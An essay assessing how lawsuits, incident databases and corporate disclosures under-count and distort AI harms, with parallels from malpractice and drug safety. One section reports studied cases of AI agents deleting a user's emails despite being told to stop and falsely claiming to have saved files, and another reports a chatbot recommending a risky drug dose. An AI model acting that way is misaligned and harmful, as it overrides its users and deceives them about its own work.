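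Blaming means holding someone else responsible. The worker has to connect his illness with his employer or the asbestos manufacturer, and believe that something could be done about it. Claiming means telling the person or company responsible and asking for a remedy. If they refuse, or offer less, the claim becomes a dispute, which may become a lawsuit.

Felstiner and colleagues thought that most cases drop out early, before any lawyer or court could count them. They also noted that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, or to complain if they do. Self-blame could greatly reduce complaints about AI harms. Someone who loses money by following a chatbot's advice may conclude that it was stupid to ask it. Companies' warnings encourage that conclusion. Alaap Shah, a lawyer quoted by the ABA Journal, says developers often argue that users who have been told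 of a system's risks are "on notice", and that this should protect the developer from liability.

Class, education and contacts affect every step. So do lawyers, who can turn a vague complaint into a legal claim or persuade the client to drop it. Felstiner and colleagues cite a study of consumer complaints in which lawyers mostly discouraged claims, because the sums were small and the lawyers didn't want to offend local businesses that might hire them. Being a lawyer herself probably helped Garcia bring her claim.

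The first step is also the hardest to study. A researcher who asks shipyard workers about their breathing may lead some of them to see it as a problem for the first time. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, an early comment on this research, says that many injuries that the victims never notice "simply have no hope of being recorded". To find out how many injuries lead to claims, researchers need a way to count injuries that doesn't depend on the injured people reporting them.

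### Malpractice claims and hospital records

Medicine offers a way to estimate how much harm lawsuits miss, because hospitals keep records on every patient, whether or not anyone complains. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, reviewers read the records of a random sample of patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984 and judged which of them had been injured by negligent treatment. Localio et al. (1991) then matched the sample with the state's data on malpractice claims.

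The reviewers found 280 patients injured by negligence, eight of whom had filed claims. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers estimated that 1.53% of such patients filed claims, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 3.2%. Even at the top of that range, about 97% of patients injured by negligence filed no claim.

Dividing total claims by total injuries would have greatly overstated how often injured patients made claims. The researchers estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries in the state and 3,570 malpractice claims, or one claim for every 7.6 injuries, which would suggest that 13% of the injured had claimed. But most of the claims in the sample came from patients in whom the reviewers had found no negligent injury. If 1.53% of the 27,179 injuries led to claims, they account for only about 416 of the 3,570, and the other 3,150 or so did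 not arise from those injuries.

The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer with an obvious stake in the argument, gives details on those other claims in *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*. According to its article, the records in the sample had led to 51 claims. The reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of them and evidence of malpractice in only nine.

These findings are based on a few claims and on reviewers' judgments from paper records, so the 1.53% figure is approximate. Some of the injuries may also have been too slight to be worth a claim.

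Fifteen years later, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, started instead with 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. They had doctors read each file to decide whether the patient had been injured and whether a medical error was to blame. The doctors found no injury in 3% of the claims, and no error in 37% of those with an injury. They described nearly a quarter of their decisions about error as close calls, and when a second doctor reviewed a file, the two agreed often, but far from always.

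This is a much better record for claimants than in the Harvard study. One likely reason is that the doctors were looking for error rather than legal negligence, and had the insurers' files as well as the medical records. Studdert and colleagues cite earlier studies that put the share of claims without merit between 40% and 80%.

In 80% of the claims, the patient had died or had a significant or major disability. Payment loosely followed merit. Of the claims with an error, 73% led to payment, compared with 28% of those without one. Counting only paid claims would therefore leave out 236 valid claims and include 145 in which the doctors had found an injury but no error.

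Studdert and colleagues doubted that lawyers' greed explained the malpractice claims that involved no medical error, because those claims were similar to the others in severity and type but led to payment less often. They suggest that patients and their lawyers often can't tell what happened until after they have made a claim. A family whose son has died and who has only a few surviving chat messages is in a similar position.

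A set of legal claims can miss nearly all of the injured and still include many people whom nobody wronged. This may well be true of AI claims too. If a court finds that ChatGPT had nothing to do with one of the deaths in the current lawsuits, the count of cases falls by one, but we learn almost nothing about how many other people were harmed and never sued.

### What a lawyer can afford to take on

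Most injured people in the United States can't pay a lawyer by the hour. They hire one on a contingency fee, so the lawyer gets a share of whatever the client wins and nothing if the client loses. The lawyer therefore has to choose cases whose fees are likely to cover their costs.

Suppose the fee is one third of the damages, the chance of winning is 30%, and the case will cost the firm $200,000 in experts, staff time and other expenses. On average the firm will earn 10% of the damages (30% of one third), so it needs damages of $2 million to break even. (If the client repays the expenses on top of the fee after a win, the figure falls to $1.4 million.) Below the break-even point, a sensible firm will turn the case down even if it believes the client.

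| Chance of winning | Cost to the firm | Damages needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200,000 | $6 million |
| 30% | $200,000 | $2 million |
| 60% | $200,000 | $1 million |
| 30% | $55,000 | $550,000 |

The death of a teenager may meet the $2 million threshold, but most other AI harms won't. A chatbot's bad tax advice might cost someone $5,000, and a faulty screening program might cost a job applicant a few months' wages. Even a delusional episode that leads to two weeks in hospital and a lost job may fall well short, unless a jury puts a high value on suffering. Hannah Madden, one of the November 2025 plaintiffs, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to quit her job and overdraw her bank account, which left her facing bankruptcy and eviction. Such losses are serious but would rarely add up to $2 million.

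Ordinary malpractice cases are more attractive to lawyers than this example. In Studdert and colleagues' sample, 56% of claims led to a payment, and the average payment was about $485,000. A lawyer on a one-third fee would have earned an average of about $90,000 per claim, counting those that paid nothing, and could have spent up to that much on each without losing money. The law on chatbots is much less settled, which lowers the chance of winning and raises the cost. Shah told the ABA Journal that no regulatory framework covers emotional or psychological harm from AI tools, although general consumer protection laws may apply.

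The last row of the table shows what happens when a firm has several similar cases. If $150,000 of the $200,000 goes on work that is useful for all of them, such as learning how the chatbot was trained, 30 clients can share that work at $5,000 each, and the cost per client drops to $55,000. This makes it worthwhile to take cases that no firm would have taken individually. It may partly explain why suits over suicides and delusions linked to chatbots have multiplied, while no firm has yet brought the expensive first case over other kinds of AI harm.

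Some harms can reach court even when each victim's loss is too small to justify the expense of suing. A class action can combine thousands of small losses, some laws make the losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyer, and non-profit groups and state governments can sue without expecting a profit. But somebody still has to decide that a harm deserves the effort, so the harms that reach court in these ways are also a selected sample.

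### Which disputes reach trial

Trials are a small and unusual sample of disputes, which limits their value as evidence, even though a judge or jury has heard both sides and a complaint gives only one. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why trials are unusual in a 1984 article, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) describes their model and how it has fared since.

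Imagine a line on which every dispute has a position, according to how badly the defendant behaved. The legal standard is a point on that line. If a case lies beyond the standard, the plaintiff would win at trial, and if it falls short, the defendant would. Both sides know where the standard is, but each can only estimate where their own case lies, and each makes random errors. From its estimate, each side works out the probability that the plaintiff will win. The case goes to trial if

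P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S) / J

where P<sub>p</sub> is the plaintiff's estimate of that probability, P<sub>d</sub> is the defendant's, C is what a trial would cost the two sides together, S is what settling would cost them, and J is the damages. In other words, they go to trial only if the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant by enough to outweigh the money that they would save by settling.

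Suppose the damages are $1 million, a trial costs $300,000 and a settlement costs $100,000. The case then goes to trial only if the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, she puts her chance at 50%. If the defendant places it one standard deviation (the typical size of the errors) lower, he puts her chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. Now suppose the case is much weaker, and the plaintiff places it two standard deviations below the legal standard and the defendant three. They disagree about the facts by just as much, but her estimate is about 2% and his is 0.1%, so they settle.

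Trials therefore consist mainly of close cases. Priest and Klein predicted that if both sides have equal amounts at stake, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial will approach 50% as both sides get better at forecasting the outcome. This would hold whether nine in ten disputes were valid or only one in ten. They concluded that one cannot infer the quality of disputes in general from win rates at trial.

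The main later criticism is that the two sides often don't have equally good information. A doctor usually knows more than the patient about what went wrong during an operation. In models that include this difference, the better-informed side tends to win more often at trial, and the economist Steven Shavell proved that any win rate is possible. Klerman and Lee add that Priest and Klein overestimated how many cases settle. Priest and Klein assumed that the roughly 99% of American cases that didn't go to trial had settled, but judges dismiss or decide many cases without a trial. The true settlement rate is around two thirds, too low for the 50% prediction to be much use. Klerman and Lee also disagree that win rates are uninformative. A change in the win rate over time, for example, can be evidence that the law or the courts have changed.

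Evidence still supports the basic claim that trials are unrepresentative. Studdert and colleagues' study of malpractice claims provides some of the best evidence, because doctors reviewed both settled and tried cases. Of the claims without an error, 23% went to trial, compared with 10% of the claims with one. Plaintiffs won only 21% of the verdicts, but 61% of the claims that ended out of court led to a payment. But in contingency-fee cases from New York City, Klerman, Lee and a colleague found that trials and settlements were worth almost the same on average.

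OpenAI knows far more than any plaintiff about how it tested ChatGPT and what its staff knew of the dangers. If the models of settlement in which one side knows more are right, it will tend to settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the rest. It also has more to lose from an early defeat than any one family does, since dozens of other plaintiffs would use the verdict. A run of victories for the company would then be weak evidence that the other claims were baseless, and no evidence about people who never sued.

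### Unreported drug reactions

Reporting a side effect is much easier than suing, because it's free and the doctor who files the report doesn't have to prove anything. Yet most side effects go unreported, so cost and legal risk can't be the only obstacles.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed studies that had estimated how many drug reactions go unreported. In studies like these, researchers look intensively for reactions in a hospital or general practice, then check how many had reached the official system as spontaneous reports. Across 37 studies from 12 countries, the median rate of under-reporting was 94%, a result quoted in *Why are there deadly drugs?* In the median study, only about one reaction in 17 was reported.

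More recent research confirms the problem and shows that the rate varies widely. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, searched for studies published from 2007 to 2021 and still called under-reporting a major limitation of voluntary systems. Even severe reactions are not reliably reported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a rare, often fatal reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% of 674 episodes in Canada over six years reached the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review cites an Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions, and another group of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, in which 47.5% of cases had been reported.

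The true number of cases is 25 times the reported number if 4% of cases are reported, and 1.4 times if 71.6% are. So it would be a mistake to multiply the number of known AI incidents by 17 just because that is the typical figure for drugs.

Some reporting systems capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. A bird strike is sudden and usually obvious, it happens in front of trained staff, and the agency collects reports through many channels. But most harm from chatbots develops over weeks in private, the only witness may be the person being harmed, and no profession has the job of noticing it. This suggests that the chance of such harm being recorded is closer to that for the Canadian skin reactions than to that for bird strikes, but the inference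 rests only on these similarities, and nobody has measured the rate.

### Barriers particular to AI

One obstacle is the contract people accept when they use AI. By accepting a company's terms of service, a user may agree to take any dispute to a private arbitrator, alone, instead of to court. The user can still bring a claim, but it may never appear in a public court file. If the terms also rule out class actions, they remove the most practical way of bringing small claims. A company may find such terms harder to enforce against someone who accepted them as a child, or against a parent who never accepted them. In that case, arbitration clauses keep living adults out of court more often than bereaved parents, which skews the public record further toward teenagers who died.

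Other people never learn that an AI system was involved. An applicant who gets a rejection email doesn't know whether a person or a program read her application. Even if she knew it was a program, she couldn't tell whether it had treated her unfairly without seeing how it scored everyone else. She therefore can't take even the first of Felstiner and colleagues' three steps. Some people do sue over such systems. The cases that Trout and colleagues checked for duplicates include *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a class action over employment discrimination filed in California in January 2026. A class action can represent people who don't know they were affected, but it still needs at least one person who found out.

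The third obstacle is getting evidence. The lawyers for Zane Shamblin's family have a 69-page transcript of his last conversation with ChatGPT, on the night he died in July 2025. Lacey's family had much less evidence. Other families may not be able to unlock the phone, or may not know that there was an account. The company may still hold the conversations, but discovery comes only after someone files a suit, and a lawyer deciding whether to risk $200,000 would want to see the conversations before filing.

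### Why chatbot deaths may be an exception

The weak point of this view is that it gives no number for the missing harm. Its supporters can explain any shortage of cases by saying that the victims haven't noticed the harm or couldn't sue. Felstiner and colleagues saw a related difficulty, which is that nobody can count injuries that the injured don't recognise without first deciding for them what counts as an injury. A researcher who counts every misleading answer as a harm will find that almost all harm goes unrecorded, while one who counts only deaths and hospital stays may get a very different result. The Harvard study avoided circular reasoning because its reviewers judged hospital records by a fixed definition, whether or not anyone had complained. Until someone does something similar for AI, any estimate of the unrecorded harm is a guess.

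The gap is probably much smaller for the deaths that dominate the news. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman in Chicago whom police had strip-searched over a routine traffic offence. She sued, won, and told her story on television, and hundreds of women then phoned the station to say that the same thing had happened to them. The publicity had led them both to name the injury and to blame the police for it. The Raine family's lawsuit probably did the same for parents whose children had used ChatGPT, and law firms' advertisements add to the effect.

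A suicide also leads the police and relatives to look for a cause. If a teenager died by suicide in the United States after the autumn of 2025 and the conversations were still on the phone, the case may be quite likely to enter the public record. It would be wrong to apply a 94% under-reporting rate from drug safety to such cases, or to use them to estimate how many job applicants or indebted users come forward.

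But publicity uncovers some deaths more readily than others, because it depends on relatives who suspect something, can open the phone and are willing to talk to a lawyer. A middle-aged man who lived alone and had lost touch with his family may have had the same kind of conversations as Adam Raine, and nobody would have a reason to look for them. Publicity can also persuade grieving families to blame a chatbot that played no part in the death, so mistaken cases are likely to increase as more real ones come to light.

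## The view that the record misstates which harms occur

Some kinds of AI harm are probably far more likely to enter the public record than others. If all kinds were equally likely to be recorded, the record would contain too few cases but would still show which harms were common and which were rare. Some researchers think this unevenness matters more than the number of missing cases. If they are right, relying on the record will lead people to worry about the wrong problems and regulators to fix them.

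A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot has most of what lawyers and reporters look for in a case. The harm is grave, and it happened on a known date to an identifiable person with a family. The defendant can pay damages. Florida's complaint puts OpenAI's valuation at over $850 billion, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The family also does not have to persuade a court to recognise a new kind of injury, because American courts have heard wrongful-death claims since the nineteenth century.

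Gradual dependence lacks most of these advantages. Someone who slowly stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company can't say what day the injury happened, and may consider the chatbot the best part of the week. Loss of skill is even harder to notice. A trainee accountant who has always left the difficult parts to AI doesn't know what she would have learned without it, and her employer may be very happy with her work.

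Small biases spread over many decisions can harm a lot of people without giving any of them a case. Suppose a hiring program lowers one group's chance of an interview from 20% to 19%. Among 100,000 applicants from that group, 1,000 lose an interview. But 81,000 get no interview, and nobody can tell which 1,000 of them the program harmed. For each of them, the chance that the program harmed them is about 1 in 81, while a civil plaintiff usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. Discrimination law allows claims based on group statistics, but somebody has to obtain the statistics first.

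### What researchers found in the databases

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or endangered children. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database, and 141 from AIAAIC, another public catalogue. For each incident, they recorded one main harm to the child, one wider harm to society, and the failure most directly responsible.

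Sexualised depictions of children and sexual exploitation made up 447 incidents, a third of the total. Addiction or compulsive use made up 79, or 6%. The coding scheme had a category for desensitisation, in which repeated exposure dulls a child's reactions, but no incident fell into it. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of the harms themselves. They expect dependence and subtle persuasion to be under-reported because such harms build up in private and seldom produce a single event to report. They had no outside measure of how common these harms are, so their expectation rests on a good argument about how harms become public.

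Their treatment of Sewell Setzer's death shows how a slow harm can disappear from the record even when the case is famous. They coded the harm as loss of life and included his months of attachment to the chatbot only under the cause, as "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". This is reasonable given the rule of one main harm per incident. But a database built this way can record dependence that ends in death only as a death, and miss similar dependence that never reaches a crisis.

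One result doesn't fit the simplest version of this view. Compulsive use is a slow harm, yet it was the most common of the psychological harms, ahead of self-harm at 69 incidents. Lawsuits over social media may explain this. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to its platforms. Once lawyers find a way to sue over a gradual harm, it has dates, plaintiffs and headlines. Jiao and colleagues did not record whether each incident came to light through a lawsuit, so their data can't confirm this explanation.

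News stories, unlike lawsuits, don't need a defendant, so the two favour slightly different harms. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, with 4,743 attached reports. Nobody knew who had built or used the system in 9.4% of the incidents, but these made up 29% of the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged a public response. Four-fifths of the incidents with no known builder or user involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. When fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school reportedly circulated in 2023, parents organised meetings, police investigated and legislators proposed new laws, although the police never recovered an image. Richards and her co-authors think the lack of anyone to hold responsible may have strengthened the reaction. They found only one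 response for incidents in which government systems had harmed the public, though some of these involved wrongful arrests.

Some types of failure may look common because a few people are interested in them. The database had seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues note that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports about such police systems. Of the incidents in which a large technology company harmed users of its own system, 41 were Tesla crashes. Crashes are easier to document because they leave a wrecked car and usually a police report, so these cases are poor evidence that cars fail more often than, for example, systems that decide benefit claims.

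Companies could correct the record by explaining what went wrong, but they rarely do. Of the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses to incidents, Richards and colleagues judged only five to be official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, and even those gave little technical detail. Most descriptions of why an AI system failed therefore come from people outside the company, who have to infer the cause from its effects.

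### Which recorded harms companies disclose

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a harm's chance of official attention depends on who can make the company pay. Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that could matter financially to investors. Using 24 types of risk, the researchers compared 1,901 AI incidents from the public databases with the companies' filings before and after each incident, to check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

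In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, which threatened their income. The filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk in the chatbot incident but not the type in the Turkish case.

| | Incidents | Share with the risk type disclosed |
|---|---|---|
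| System failures (errors, breakdowns, attacks on the system) | 796 | 67% |
| Social system harms (to public information, democracy or the distribution of power) | 169 | 2% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |

Companies disclosed only 1% of the social harms before they happened. To test whether this was just because they disclosed few AI risks of any kind, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. If the kind of harm made no difference, companies would have disclosed 29% of the social harms in advance.

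They suggest that harms to the public at large seldom give any individual a claim, so these harms never become a financial risk for companies. Their results on fraud are consistent with this. Companies failed to disclose the risk type in 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved scammers using a platform's tools or advertisements. The victims bear those losses, and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

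This study compares filings with databases, and all 169 social harms were already in a database, so it can't show which harms the databases miss. It also excludes privately held companies such as OpenAI. The researchers counted even a vague sentence about AI errors as disclosure, so 67% is a high estimate. They observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. The link with liability is their interpretation, but it fits the pattern well.

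### Misbehaviour that injures nobody

Some AI failures are worth knowing about even when nobody gets hurt, because they might be early signs of much more dangerous behaviour. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of AI systems disregarding instructions or deceiving their users. They argue that databases built from news reports are badly suited to finding these cases, because journalists prefer stories with human interest and serious harm, and incidents with misbehaving coding tools usually involve neither.

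They instead collected posts on X that included screenshots or links to AI conversations, and had a language model score the evidence. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents from the five months starting in October 2025. In one, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop. In another, a coding assistant twice told a user it had saved his files when it hadn't, and he lost the data. Most of the damage was minor or easy to reverse.

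News selection only partly explains why such cases are missing from the databases. An incident database requires an alleged harm or near harm, so editors would probably reject many of these 698 incidents even if a newspaper had covered them. X is also selective, because users have to notice the misbehaviour and think it worth posting, so a successful deception would not appear. The evidence was often thin too, with 516 of the incidents receiving the lowest qualifying score, five out of nine. Still, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a whole class of failures by looking outside the news.

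### How legal claims shape the account of what went wrong

Lawsuits affect both which failures people hear about and how people describe them. Sam Nelson, a student in California, had been asking ChatGPT how to take drugs safely. One night in May 2025, after drinking and taking a high dose of kratom, a herbal supplement, he asked whether Xanax would relieve his nausea. ChatGPT warned that the mixture might be unsafe, then recommended a dose in case he took it anyway. His mother found his body later that day.

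She first blamed the drugs, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, a reprinted New York Times report. Then she read the conversations. In 2026 she and her husband sued OpenAI, alleging wrongful death, a defective design and the unauthorised practice of medicine. Other plaintiffs have accused the company of failing to warn users or of deceiving them about safety. The details of these claims vary by state, but each requires a different account of the product, and each would give a different account of Nelson's death:

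| Claim | What the plaintiff must allege | What went wrong in Nelson's case, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was dangerous as designed, and the design caused the harm | OpenAI built a chatbot that goes along with users' bad ideas |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning | OpenAI did not make clear that following the chatbot's advice on drugs could kill |
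| Deceptive safety claims | The company made statements about the product that would mislead consumers | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not |
| Unlicensed medical practice | The chatbot did something that the law reserves for licensed professionals | ChatGPT recommended a dose to a particular person |

Someone who alleges defective design has to show that the company should have built the product differently. One strange answer that the chatbot never repeated would make a weak case, so lawyers concentrate on lasting features such as flattery and a human-like manner. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is another reason to do this. Alexandra Lahav, a law professor at Cornell, told the New York Times that the cases are "on the line between speech and a product". OpenAI has argued that the Raine family's demand for a chatbot that won't discuss self-harm would violate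 the amendment. That objection is easier to answer if the complaint is about the chatbot's design than if it is about the ideas in its replies.

A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew or should have known, so lawyers look for ignored internal warnings and describe users as unaware of the danger. In an unlicensed-practice claim, the wrong is giving medical advice at all, so the accuracy of the advice matters less. Such a claim suits Nelson's parents, whose demands include a pause in ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their medical records for personalised advice.

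A deception claim requires a misleading statement. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot in which OpenAI describes its parental controls as "Built with safety in mind", as News From The States reported. The first numbered paragraph follows and consists only of the words "Not so."

A state that sues over deception generally doesn't have to prove that the statement injured any particular person, so it can include harms that develop slowly and that no private plaintiff could afford to litigate. Florida alleges that users "have lost critical thinking skills" and that minors have become addicted, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). But Florida presents these harms mainly as things that OpenAI concealed. A researcher who sorted lawsuits by their main claim would therefore file this one under deceptive marketing, and the resulting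 count would still omit the loss of skill.

A classification of AI failures based on legal complaints will include many deliberate design choices and few honest accidents. That may be accurate for chatbot companies, but plaintiffs would make much the same claims if it weren't, because those who blame an unavoidable accident usually lose. One lawyer, Meetali Jain, had also been involved in nearly half of the two dozen or more chatbot suits that The Star counted, so her understanding of how chatbots harm people has probably shaped a large part of the record.

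Researchers who classify failures independently also have trouble doing so consistently. Jiao and colleagues had two of their coders separately classify the same 150 incidents. The coders' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.8, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failure types as provisional.

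The law can also change how failures are labelled. If the courts accept OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, plaintiffs will have less reason to allege defective design and more reason to allege negligence or deception. A chart of failure types by year would then show design defects declining, even if the chatbot's answers had not changed.

### Eight complaints with long identical passages

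On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general, from Arizona to West Virginia, sued OpenAI, all accusing it mainly of making unfounded claims about safety. Nebraska's suit was "for Deceiving Nebraskans about the Safety of ChatGPT", according to the Nebraska Attorney General's Office's *Archived News*. The states coordinated these suits, according to Bernard and Hendrix, as the shared counsel and identical passages suggest, so the suits are weaker evidence of a pattern than eight independent ones would be.

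If eight investigators who had never spoken to each other reached the same conclusion, each would add something to our confidence in it. Eight signatures on much the same text add far less. Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which someone averages several measurements that tend to be wrong in the same direction:

effective number of measurements = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of measurements and r is the correlation between any two of them. Eight measurements with a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Nobody has measured a correlation for the complaints, and legal allegations are not numbers to average. But passages copied word for word come close to perfect correlation, because any mistake in a shared passage appears in every complaint that contains it.

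Bernard and Hendrix say that many of the claims in the shared text also echo those the states had just settled with Meta, such as the accusations that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged and collects children's data without proper consent. Florida's earlier suit relies partly on cases that were already in court. It uses Adam Raine's death to illustrate the danger to minors and cites the shooting at Florida State University, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

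The eight complaints differ in places. Montana's complaint includes a claim under the state's privacy law, and Iowa's has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These differences partly reflect what each state's law allows, so Montana's privacy claim is not evidence that Montanans have lost more privacy than Nebraskans.

The copying doesn't make the allegations false either. If the shared lawyers have good evidence, that evidence is equally strong whether it appears in one complaint or eight. And eight attorneys general thought the case worth bringing, which matters to anyone trying to predict what OpenAI will have to pay or change.

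The states' examples mostly concern physical harm, such as violence, suicide and dangerous medical advice, although they also mention bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Even lawyers who don't need an injured client seem to find deaths more persuasive than other harms.

### Serious harms and measurable harms

A defender of the record could reply that the law is selective for good reasons. Courts and legislatures have had centuries to decide which injuries deserve a remedy, and they put death and fraud ahead of wasted time. If a million people each lose an hour to bad advice from a chatbot, they lose 114 years in total, about as much as two people who die 57 years early. Even so, it would arguably be right for the record to include the two deaths and leave out the million lost hours.

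This reply works only if the common harm is that small. If each of the million loses a week, the total is over 19,000 years, equivalent to more than 300 such deaths. We can't learn from the record which figure is closer to the truth, because it leaves out the common harm.

Existing legal categories fit old kinds of harm better than new ones. Ted Mermin, who directs a consumer law centre at Berkeley, told the New York Times that "the law is built by analogy". Lawyers can adapt arguments about dangerous cars to a chatbot that encourages a suicide, but nothing in car litigation helps someone whose judgment has slowly got worse. Company disclosures have also changed much faster than the seriousness of the harms could have. Allmendinger and colleagues found that before 2024, companies failed to disclose the risk type in 85% of incidents involving discrimination or toxic content that affected whole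 groups, but in only 3% since.

The defender's better argument is that diffuse harms are hard to establish by any method. In the hiring example, a researcher would need about 25,000 applicants from each of two otherwise identical groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 19%. To show that chatbots erode a skill, researchers would have to follow chatbot users for months or years and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots. Until someone does this, a claim that millions are losing their ability to think deserves more doubt than a coroner's report of a death. But the cause of a sudden harm can also be hard to establish. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks that nobody can isolate a single cause in most of the chatbot cases.

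But these measurements are much harder for outsiders than for the companies. A large employer may process 50,000 applications in a year, and could look for the bias in an afternoon. According to Levy, OpenAI answered the eight states partly by saying that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average would be the same whether almost every teenager used it briefly or 2% used it for five hours a day and the rest for about nine minutes. OpenAI could show which is closer by publishing how many teenagers use ChatGPT for hours at a time.

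## The view that lawsuits and reporting reveal hidden harm

Parties to a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal data it refuses to publish, which journalists and academics cannot do. In American civil cases, discovery lets each side demand documents, including emails, test results and databases, that are relevant to the dispute and proportionate to what is at stake. Lawyers can also question employees under oath in depositions and subpoena evidence from people outside the case, and a judge can penalise anyone who refuses.

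People who value lawsuits for revealing hidden harm can accept much of the criticism about selection, because a single internal memo can show that a company knew about a harm even if the plaintiff is atypical. The best evidence for this view comes from medicines.

### What drug lawsuits uncovered

Kesselheim and Avorn (2007), in *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks*, reviewed lawsuits and government investigations over eight prescription drugs. One was Bayer's cholesterol drug cerivastatin, which left the market after doctors linked it to 31 deaths. Documents from the litigation revealed that by 1999 Bayer had received reports suggesting ten times the risk of severe muscle breakdown found with similar drugs, and had not processed all of them. "If the FDA asks for bad news, we have to give," one official wrote, but the company couldn't give what it didn't have. (The FDA is the American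 drug regulator.)

Regulators have also withheld information. The FDA approved the painkiller valdecoxib for some conditions but not for acute pain. At the manufacturer's request, it then refused to release the safety data from the acute pain trials. It released most of the data only after the consumer group Public Citizen sued. According to Public Citizen, the FDA's medical officer had found an excess of serious adverse events, including death.

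The antidepressant paroxetine is a more complicated example. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, found that GlaxoSmithKline had not published trials showing an increased risk of suicide among adolescents. Kesselheim and Avorn write that his lawsuit and investigations led the company to release the data, and that an FDA warning followed. But the lawsuit can't have prompted the warning they cite, which dates from March 2004, because Spitzer didn't sue until June.

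Kesselheim and Avorn acknowledge that new trials and experience with the drugs also contributed to the changes they describe. They still conclude that lawyers and their clients often end up as "drug safety researchers of last resort". Their review is good evidence that litigation can reveal hidden risks, but it can't show how often this happens, because they chose drugs that had recently been in court. To estimate that, they would have needed a sample of all drug lawsuits, including those in which lawyers searched the company's files and found nothing.

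### Vioxx and Bendectin

The painkiller rofecoxib, sold by Merck as Vioxx, is the best known of the eight. In November 2000 the New England Journal of Medicine published a trial comparing it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. The article reported 17 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib and four among those taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts.

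Five years later, a subpoena drew public attention to three more heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group, that the article had left out. Including them raised the ratio from just over 4:1 to 5:1. The journal's editors published an expression of concern. The trial's authors replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date they had set in advance. However, the article had counted stomach problems, on which rofecoxib did better, for a month longer.

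By then, as Kesselheim and Avorn note, the drug was already off the market. Merck had withdrawn it in September 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with rofecoxib as with a placebo. Merck had also given the FDA the three missing cases, which had been on the agency's website since 2001. So the lawyers showed what had been missing from the article that doctors read, which matters for judging Merck, but they did not discover that rofecoxib was dangerous and added little to what scientists knew about it.

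Bendectin shows how litigation can go wrong. Millions of pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In October 1979, a lawyer handling Bendectin cases prompted the National Enquirer, a tabloid, to publish a story linking the drug with birth defects, and lawsuits then multiplied. The manufacturer won about two thirds of the trials, but it stopped selling the drug in 1983 because of the cost of fighting the lawsuits. Studies found no measurable increase in birth defects among babies whose mothers had taken Bendectin, compared with babies whose mothers had not, and in 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again.

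About 3% of babies have a serious birth defect, so among every million women who took Bendectin, about 30,000 would have had an affected baby even if the drug was harmless. Each of those 30,000 women could truthfully say that she took the drug and that her baby was born with a defect.

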